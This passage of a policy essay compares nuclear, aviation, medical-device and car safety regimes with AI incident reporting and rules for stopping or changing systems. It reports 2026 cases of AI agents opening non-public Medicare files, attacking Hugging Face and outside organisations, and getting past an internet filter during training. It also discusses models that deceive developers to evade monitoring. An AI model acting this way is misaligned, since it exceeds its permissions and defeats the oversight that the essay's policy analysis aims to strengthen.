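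The FDA's rule for medical devices sets a better starting point for the reporting period. A manufacturer generally counts as aware of a reportable event as soon as any of its employees is. The company can't gain time by leaving the news with a junior engineer while a committee evaluates it, though it can still dispute whether the information reasonably suggested a reportable event.

The AI laws are weakest on hazards discovered before they cause harm. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the article will have little practical effect before those dates. Under the Code of Practice, a discovery alone can trigger a duty to report. A developer must update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined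 its argument for accepting the risks. A dangerous interaction with another company's model could qualify. But the update is due only within a reasonable time, so a developer could take weeks.

California's exception for deception doesn't require an injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawmakers evidently accepted that some discoveries should be reported before they cause harm. However, the exception covers only deception, so it leaves out a dangerous interaction between two systems that aren't deceiving their developers.

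None of these duties would reliably ensure that the other company finds out. The plant's operator reports to the NRC, not to the grid company, and the grid company has no duty to tell the NRC about its own controller.

### The dispute over burden

The nuclear reporting duty dates from 1980, when the NRC responded to the Three Mile Island accident by requiring operators to report 12 types of event within an hour. Operators have been trying to shorten the list ever since. At the NRC's *Public Meeting to Discuss the Proposed Rulemaking on Reporting Requirements* (2021), Lisa Regner, who led the agency's work on operating experience, said that after operators call, staff brief managers on unanalysed conditions, look for trends, assess risks and share some events with regulators abroad. Operators don't see much of this work, and reporting may seem like a waste of time to them.

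The revision in 2000 drew 27 letters, nearly all from utilities. The utilities objected most strongly to a proposed duty to report any seriously degraded component if similar components in the plant might have the same problem. They argued that they would have to screen every failure. The NRC narrowed the duty to cases in which one cause could have disabled safety equipment in two or more different systems. It expected fewer reports than under the old duty to report conditions outside the design basis, which it was dropping. The narrower version still covers many common-cause failures, so it was probably a good compromise.

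The NRC also relaxed the deadlines. Operators used to have one or four hours to report most events by telephone and 30 days to report in writing. Utilities said 60 days for the written report would let them finish their engineering studies and send fewer corrections. They also asked the NRC to count the new eight-hour telephone deadline from "occurrence or discovery". The NRC refused to add this to the regulation, saying its guidelines already covered the few cases that needed an evaluation first. The 2024 guidelines give operators much of what they wanted.

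North Carolina opposed part of the change. It wanted to keep the four-hour deadline for reporting radioactive releases, contaminated patients and events that would lead to a news release. The state's radiation experts advise its officials independently, and it argued that getting information from a plant during an incident is hard unless federal rules require the plant to report quickly. The NRC kept the four-hour deadline for events involving a news release or another government agency, but gave operators eight hours to report a contaminated patient.

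In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to drop every immediate notification requirement except those for emergencies, according to the NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). Regner told the NRC meeting that most of the comments on the petition came from the industry and generally supported it. This support is therefore weak evidence of the public interest. Other commenters objected that the NRC should know about these events and share them outside the agency. In the NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2024), the staff recommended dropping six of these requirements but keeping the one for unanalysed conditions. One staff member formally dissented, partly because the public would learn less and NRC inspectors at the plants might have to fill the gap. In *50.72 Proposed Rule*, Sieracki planned for a final version to reach the Commission in February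 2026, but the regulation still contained all six requirements that July.

The estimated savings were small. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* calculated that dropping the six duties and letting operators report online would save the industry $3,995,000 in operating costs over 1,431 reactor-years. That is

$3,995,000 ÷ 1,431 ≈ $2,800

per reactor per year, which is trivial for a power station. A better argument for the industry is that the people making the call may be the same people who are dealing with the problem. The analysis accepts that longer deadlines would let them concentrate on the plant first.

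### Reports that operators later withdraw

An operator who reports quickly will sometimes be wrong. In one example from the NRC's guidelines, tests on a plant's fuel suggested that 12 fuel assemblies might be leaking, in addition to four confirmed leaks. Further tests showed that the 12 readings came from radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel. Under the 2024 definition of discovery, the operator could wait for the further tests and would not have had to call. An operator who had called after the first tests would have had to retract the notification.

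Before writing those guidelines, the NRC studied data on submitted and retracted notifications, and it discussed the problem with the industry in August 2023. It concluded that counting the deadline from when a condition occurs may lead to more retractions for this duty than for others, and called the result an "unwarranted burden". But the guidelines give no figures, so a reader can't tell how often operators retracted notifications. The NRC's own cost analysis also weakens the case, because it found that longer deadlines would avoid some reports that operators later withdraw, but with only marginal savings.

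Even a high rate of withdrawals can be acceptable. Suppose that an unnecessary report costs $5,000 in staff time, and that early warning of a real hazard saves $10 million on average. Reporting is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the hazard is real exceeds

5,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0005,

or one in 2,000. If one report in 100 were right, operators would withdraw the other 99, and the system would still save far more than it cost. The calculation leaves out the attention of the people reading the reports, who may start to skim after the fiftieth false alarm. That is a good reason to sort reports by urgency, but a weak one for delaying all of them until the evaluation is complete.

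### An AI agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If this incident had counted as one and OpenAI had learned of it on 31 August, the deadline would have been 5 September, and the notice would have been at least five days late. If OpenAI had learned of it on 1 August, the notice would have been 35 days late. The notice would have met California's 15-day deadline if OpenAI learned of the incident on or after 26 August.

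Whether either duty applied is much less certain. Opening the files may not have been serious enough for the Code, and it fits California's definition only if it involved catastrophic harm or the kind of deception the definition covers. Even if both duties had applied, they would have required OpenAI to tell the AI Office in Brussels and an emergency agency in California, but not Australia, which could have checked the portal and closed the gap.

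The meaning of "learned" could also change the result. If OpenAI's staff saw a suspicious log entry in August but finished their evaluation on 9 September, the notice would have come only a day after discovery as the NRC defines it. Under the FDA's approach, the reporting period would probably have started in August.

Between one and three months passed before OpenAI knew about the incident, and another 10 to 40 days after that. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second period. Shortening the first would take better monitoring of agents or a duty to check their records regularly.

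### Ortega's proposal

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) sets out a mandatory system for reporting and responding to incidents involving the most capable AI models. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a *national security case*, a safety case arguing that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat, for instance by helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response.

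After the emergency, the agency could also demand documents and access to the model to find the cause, and it could order every relevant developer to improve its security, including those that had no incident. Most reporting laws don't give regulators this second power, so a regulator may collect a warning without being able to make other companies act on it.

Suppose a developer claims its model can't help an amateur break into a water company's control system, and a tester then shows that it can. The developer has 24 hours to report this, even though nobody has attacked anything, because the claim is now weaker. This definition, like the one in Part 53, refers to a particular analysis.

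Ortega's definition also depends on what the developer thought to analyse. If a danger never occurred to the developer, the safety case may contain no claim about it for an event to weaken. The definition would still work if the case included a broad claim, such as that the model poses no unacceptable threat to national security, because any new danger would count against that claim. But a developer who wanted to report less could write only narrow claims, so the agency would have to review the wording before release.

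The proposal covers only models that the public can already use, though Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so a regime limited to public releases might not have covered the most serious known incident of 2026. Whether it would have covered the Medicare incident depends on which model was running and whether that model's case included the claim that agents do not open files without permission.

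Ortega defends the design by comparing AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, three fields that could kill thousands of people and already have incident regimes. The comparison shows why a government would want early warning. It gives weaker support for copying the details of those regimes, because reactor operators know fairly well what normal behaviour looks like and AI developers often don't.

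The most obvious practical objection is over-reporting. Almost any successful jailbreak weakens a claim about safeguards a little. If a developer found 1,000 of them a week, it would have to send the agency 52,000 notices a year, and the agency could easily miss a serious one. The NRC had the same problem with equipment out for repair, and responded by adding the word "significantly" and publishing examples. An AI agency could do the same, requiring weekly summaries of minor jailbreaks and a report within 24 hours of anything that changes the conclusion of the case. It would need to revise its examples often.

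Liability is harder to deal with because a report is a dated record that the company knew about a danger, and a lawyer for somebody the model later harms will ask for it. A company might then prefer not to investigate, and a reporting duty that starts only at discovery rewards that choice. Aviation has a partial solution in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI could stop regulators from punishing a developer for what it reports on time, while leaving it liable for harm and for anything it hides. Victims would reasonably object if the protection also kept the report out of court.

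Publishing a report about a new jailbreak within a day, as the NRC does with most of its notices, could show attackers how to use it before anyone has blocked it. But if the report stays secret, other developers may release models with the same weakness, and nobody outside the agency can check whether it acted. California's law favours secrecy and gives the public only anonymised summaries. A compromise would be to tell the agency at once, affected parties within days, and the public once a fix exists or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. Security researchers already handle software flaws in much this way. Under such a rule, the Australian government would count as an affected party and would not have had to wait for OpenAI to decide when to contact it.

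## Stopping, continuing or changing a system after the discovery

Inspectors at the invented plant have found the thin feedwater pipe, and the operator has called the NRC. The reactor is still running at full power. The licence already sets out most of what the operator must do next, in binding rules called *technical specifications*. These list the equipment that has to work and the steps to take when it doesn't.

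### Reaching a safe state

The quickest step is to switch feedwater control from the learned component to a conventional controller. That stops the slow swing in flow that has been wearing away the pipe, and it costs almost nothing.

Shutting down is a harder decision. Under the standard technical specifications for Westinghouse-designed pressurised-water reactors, a plant that loses one backup feedwater pump must repair it within 72 hours or shut down. But if no backup feedwater pump is available, the same rules suspend every requirement to shut down until one works again.

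Shutting down a plant that has no backup feedwater could create a need for that backup, because a reactor keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. It gives off about 7% of its full heat just after shutdown and about 1% a few hours later. If a reactor produces 300 megawatts of heat at full power, something has to remove about 21 megawatts immediately after shutdown.

The backup pumps at the invented plant work, but they deliver water through the thin pipe. So whether the operators should shut down promptly or hold the plant steady depends on whether those pumps count as available.

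### Whether the equipment can still do its job

Reactor staff answer that question with an *operability determination*, a judgement on whether safety equipment can still do the job that the licence relies on. A senior operator on shift makes it, with help from engineers. Under the NRC's inspection guidance, the operator needs a reasonable expectation, not proof, that the equipment would work. But the operator must assume that the accident happens, so nobody may argue that the pumps are acceptable because the plant is unlikely to need them this month.

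For a pipe, engineers can start from a simple formula. The wall must be at least as thick as the water pressure times the pipe's radius, divided by the stress that the metal may safely bear. At normal pressure that might be

7 megapascals × 200 mm ÷ 120 megapascals ≈ 11.7 mm.

The pipe wall has thinned from 24 mm to 12 mm, which is just thick enough to pass. But in an accident the backup pumps would start suddenly, and if that raised the pressure by 10%, the wall would need to be about 12.8 mm thick. Since the determination assumes the accident, the pipe does not pass, and the operator must treat both backup pumps as unavailable.

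No formula like this exists for a neural network. Suppose the plant relied on a network to drop the control rods, and the network once behaved oddly. The operator on shift would have little basis for predicting whether it would work. The cautious response is to treat it as failed, but then every unexplained oddity could lead to a shutdown. Besides the difficulty of licensing learned components, this is a practical reason to keep them out of safety functions.

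### Temporary limits and repairs

With both backup pumps unavailable, the operators would hold the power steady and connect a portable pump to the steam generator through its own hose before shutting down. Nuclear engineers call such steps *compensatory measures*. These measures also need a review because they can create new hazards. For example, a hose that runs through a fire door keeps the door open.

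When the technical specifications would force a shutdown that is riskier than waiting, an operator can ask the NRC for *enforcement discretion*, a decision not to enforce a particular requirement for a short time.

Replacing the pipe with one of the original thickness returns the plant to the state described in the safety analysis, so the replacement usually needs no new approval. But the analysis still has a gap, because the new pipe would wear out in the same way. The engineers have to add the swing to their list of initiating events, calculate how fast it removes metal, and limit how often the valve may move. They will probably also want to retrain the component to move the valve less.

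### Which changes need approval

Reactor operators change their plants all the time. By a 2015 estimate, staff at each US reactor screen about 475 proposed changes a year, of which about five need a full evaluation. The governing regulation is 10 CFR 50.59. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator may change the plant described in its safety analysis report without approval unless the change alters the technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. The table combines some of them:

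| The operator needs approval if the change would | Example at the invented plant |
|---|---|
| Make a known accident or malfunction more than minimally more likely | The retrained component closes the valve far more often |
| Make the consequences of one more than minimally worse | A different valve leaks radioactive steam after an accident |
| Create the possibility of an accident "of a different type" | A burst pipe cuts off the normal and backup supplies together |
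| Create the possibility of a malfunction "with a different result" | The flow swings without ever triggering a shutdown |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier, such as the fuel's metal casing | The operator raises the permitted casing temperature |
| Depart from the approved method of analysis | A neural network replaces the physics model |

The older regulation, reproduced in the Federal Register (1998), used "different type" for both accidents and malfunctions. That wording was awkward for digital equipment because a computer can fail in ways that a mechanical controller can't. The NRC (1999) described a staff proposal to allow malfunctions of a new type if the operator had already evaluated their result. The final rule adopted "different result" for malfunctions and kept "different type" for accidents (Federal Register, 1999).

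Retraining the feedwater component probably counts as a change even if the wiring and code stay the same, because the definition includes modifications that affect how a plant controls a function. The malfunction test then depends on what the new version could do to the plant. Suppose the safety analysis report covers a closed valve, which makes the fuel overheat, and a valve stuck wide open, which makes the reactor too cold. If the retrained component can do nothing worse than cause one of these, the result is the same and the test requires no approval, but if it could cause a swing that wears out the pipe, the result is different and approval is required.

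The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rejected the reasoning that an operator has no earlier result to compare with if the old report never analysed swings. When it answered comments on the industry's guidance for digital changes, it called this reasoning "not adequate to meet 10 CFR 50.59". The Nuclear Energy Institute revised the guidance in May 2020, and the NRC now lists that version in its own guide to the regulation.

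The accident test is harder to apply. Analysts routinely study a burst feedwater pipe, but they assume the backup pumps can still deliver water. A burst that cuts off both supplies is arguably a different type of accident. But industry guidance limits this test to accidents about as likely as those already in the report, so the operator again needs a frequency that nobody can measure for a newly retrained network. The operator of the invented plant could hardly call the swing too unlikely after two years of it, but another plant's operator might.

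Both tests concern what a change makes possible, which nobody can determine by reading a network's weights. Engineers could run the old and new versions on the same recorded and simulated inputs and investigate every difference, though they would miss differences that appear only on untested inputs. Conventional equipment that limits how far, how fast and how often the valve can move would give better evidence, because it restricts every version of the network. An operator with such limits in place might justify many rounds of retraining without approval. It would have to reassess if retraining gave the component a new function, such as starting the backup pumps. The industry's 2020 draft guidance, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed, specifically identifies combining previously separate functions as a concern.

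The operator makes these judgements itself. It must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. If it retrained the component every three months, it could install eight versions before the NRC read about the first. Small increases could also add up, because the regulation treats earlier changes as part of the report against which the operator compares the next one. Eight increases of 10% each would more than double the failure rate:

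1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1.

Contested licence amendments will usually follow a 12-month schedule under the hearing rules published in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Three more retrainings could fall due before the first was approved. This delay gives operators a strong reason to decide that a change needs no approval.

### The 2026 proposal

The NRC's July 2026 proposal, which includes the new event thresholds, would let operators use risk calculations to show that the likelihood of an accident or malfunction has increased no more than minimally. The agency declined to allow this in 1999, when risk assessment was less mature. Operators would also have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins.

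According to ACRS, a change could add less than 5 in 10 million per year to the frequency of core damage, and less than a tenth of that to the frequency of large early releases. Suppose that one wrong closure of the feedwater valve in 100,000 ends in core damage. The retrained component could then cause up to

0.0000005 ÷ 0.00001 = 0.05

extra closures a year. If the old version closed the valve once in ten years, the new one could do so about once in seven. That seems tolerable for a plant with good backups. But showing from experience that the new version meets this limit would take about 20 years without a wrong closure. The proposal requires a risk assessment that fully covers the change, and an assessment that merely guesses the network's failure rate arguably doesn't.

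The plant's total core damage frequency would also have to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. But a plant that started at 2 in 100,000 per year could make about 160 changes of the largest permitted size before reaching that limit.

ACRS members supported the idea but found little guidance on how an operator should judge whether defence in depth and safety margins remain adequate. NRC staff now check those judgements when they review amendments. The committee recommended that early inspections of self-approved changes focus on these judgements.

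The "different type" and "different result" tests would remain alongside the risk figures. An operator would still need approval if a retrained component could cause a new kind of swing, however small the calculated risk. This is probably the proposal's most important safeguard for learned components.

The proposal would also change the rules for methods of analysis. Operators can currently change a method without approval mainly when the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or when the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. If an old method predicts a peak fuel temperature of 1,150°C and a newer one predicts 1,000°C, the operator would normally need permission to use the newer method because its result is less conservative, even though it may be more accurate. Under the proposal, the NRC could instead approve the operator's programme for checking its models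 against data and measuring their uncertainty. The operator could then adopt new methods that pass the programme's checks.

The NRC argues, fairly, that the present rule discourages better tools. But an operator could use the extra 150 degrees of apparent margin to justify other changes, so an error in the checking programme could affect many decisions. ACRS members added that new reactor designs may lack the operating experience such a programme needs. Reactors licensed through the Licensing Modernization Project already have their own risk-based process for changes, set out in a guide that the NRC (2026) issued in June.

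Like the event thresholds, the revision of 10 CFR 50.59 was not yet final in late November. In July the NRC's chairman said the commissioners would review a final version "around the end of this year or perhaps early next year", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In October the agency finalised a separate rule on reusing government test data, FedScoop reported.

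### One fault in many machines

If 100 plants use the same faulty feedwater component, repairing it at one plant leaves the problem at the other 99. The NRC can warn those plants immediately, but according to its *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, legally binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. To impose a new requirement on existing plants, the agency must normally show that the requirement would substantially improve safety and that the improvement would justify the cost. It can disregard cost if the public would otherwise lack adequate protection, and it does not have to show either when making plants comply with existing rules.

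The NRC has sometimes acted quickly. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because the designers' computer program had incorrectly added up the earthquake forces on pipes. The operators no longer had a valid analysis to justify running the reactors, and the NRC treated that as reason enough to stop them, although no earthquake had occurred and no pipe had broken. After Fukushima, the NRC took a year to order every American plant to prepare portable equipment for a long loss of power.

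The FAA's equivalent is an *airworthiness directive*, which it can issue when an aircraft has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in others of the same design. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft that doesn't comply. A directive can require anything from an inspection to new software.

After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added instructions for pilots to the flight manual, and it let the aircraft keep flying. The directive relied on pilots recognising the fault and responding correctly, an assumption that had failed in the first crash. In December the agency estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 45-year lifetime, or one every three years. It expected the instructions to reduce the risk while Boeing rewrote the software, but the second crash came four months after the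 directive. The agency then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

Carmakers can often carry out a recall by sending new software to every car overnight, which is much faster than replacing parts, but no regulator has to approve the fix first. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars and added warnings for inattentive drivers. Four months later, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, after about 20 crashes involving updated cars. Waymo's cars still entered construction zones after its June 2026 recall.

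An update can also give every car the same new fault. Suppose a retrained driving system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and 3,000 cars each drive ten hours a day. If all the cars receive the update at once, they will make about 30 dangerous errors on the first day. If only 30 cars receive it, they will make about three in ten days, which gives the company a 95% chance of seeing at least one before it updates the rest.

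### Approving a range of changes in advance

Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will retrain and test the software, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan needs a new review, and the manufacturer can't release a version that fails the plan's tests.

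A similar plan for the feedwater component might allow retraining every three months on the plant's own records, with the same sensors and the same limits on the valve. Each version would have to handle a fixed set of simulated emergencies and move the valve no more often than the last one. This would suit learned components better than choosing between waiting a year and relying on the operator's own judgement. But the tests cover only the hazards that the plan's writers anticipated. A plan written before anyone found the thin pipe would probably have had no test for swings, and every version could have passed while wearing out the metal. Advance approval therefore needs a rule that suspends the plan when anyone finds a hazard it doesn't cover.

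The EU's Machinery Regulation puts part of this duty on manufacturers from 20 January 2027. For machines with *self-evolving behaviour*, such as a factory robot that keeps learning, the risk assessment must include hazards that may arise later from the machine's intended evolution, if they are foreseeable when it goes on sale. The robot must also stay within its defined task and movement space as it learns. This limit is probably more useful than the forecast because it also covers behaviour nobody foresaw. If someone later makes an unplanned change that creates a new hazard and requires significant new protection, they take on the manufacturer's duties. This rule is close to the American test for a different result, but it transfers responsibility to whoever made the change instead of requiring a regulator's permission.

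### The training pauses of 2026

No licence sets out what an AI developer must do after discovering an unanalysed hazard, so in the summer of 2026 the companies decided for themselves. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models. The pause covered training aimed at preparing models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

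Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company ended that run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. At the end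 of the month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Tying a restart to safeguards is better than tying it to a date, because waiting doesn't fix the problem. But nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the company is confident. The engineers at the invented plant have a number, 12.8 mm, that an inspector could measure. A comparable condition for an AI developer might be that the training computers have no internet connection. Testing alone would be a weaker condition. If a run included a million agent tasks, the developer would need about three million test tasks without an escape to show with 95% confidence that the run would cause fewer than one escape on average.

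### Weighing a stop

Stopping a training run is expensive but rarely dangerous, because the developer can save the model and continue later. If a run used 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a two-week pause would waste at most about $67 million, and less if the chips did other work. The developer may worry more about falling behind competitors who keep training. Falling behind would hurt the company, but that is a better reason for a rule that applies to every developer than for continuing with a known fault.

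A company that weighs the costs itself may also reach the wrong answer. Suppose that repairing the thin pipe now means 21 days without power sales, at $1 million a day, while waiting six months for a planned shutdown would cost nothing extra. The pipe has a 1% chance of bursting in that time, one burst in ten would damage the core, and such an accident would cost $10 billion. The expected cost of waiting is

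0.01 × 0.1 × $10 billion = $10 million,

so the cheaper choice is to keep running. Yet the chance of core damage would be 1 in 1,000 over six months, a rate 20 times the ceiling in the NRC's 2026 proposal. The company would probably also pay only part of the cost of an accident, though it would bear the whole cost of the shutdown. Fixed repair times in the technical specifications take this decision out of its hands.

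Sometimes the people at risk are safer if the faulty system stays in use. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling a type of heart defibrillator wire that could fracture, after doctors had implanted it in more than 200,000 patients. Doctors left most of the working wires in place and monitored them, because surgery to remove one can kill the patient.

Withdrawing a widely used AI model could cause similar problems. A hospital that has relied on one for years to sort urgent cases may no longer have enough staff who can do the job quickly by hand. Restoring the previous version would often be safer than switching the model off, if the developer has kept that version ready to run and it doesn't have the same fault. Hospitals would still need to practise working without either version, since a newly discovered hazard could affect both.
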